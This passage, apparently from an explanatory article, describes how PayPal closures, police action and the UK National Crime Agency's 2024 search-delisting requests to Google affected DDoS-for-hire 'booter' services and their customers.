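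The same obstacle can stop some people and only redirect others. Vu and colleagues describe how PayPal closures put off many booter customers and cost the sellers a lot of revenue, but the sellers carried on by taking cryptocurrency. On forums, some booter users said police action had made them stop, while others had changed their methods or moved to another site.

Britain's National Crime Agency has since tried to stop newcomers from finding booters. Between April and August 2024 it sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from search results, and they have almost disappeared from search engines. Removing them from search does little to stop customers who already know an address, but it may prevent a teenager who has only heard of booters from finding one.
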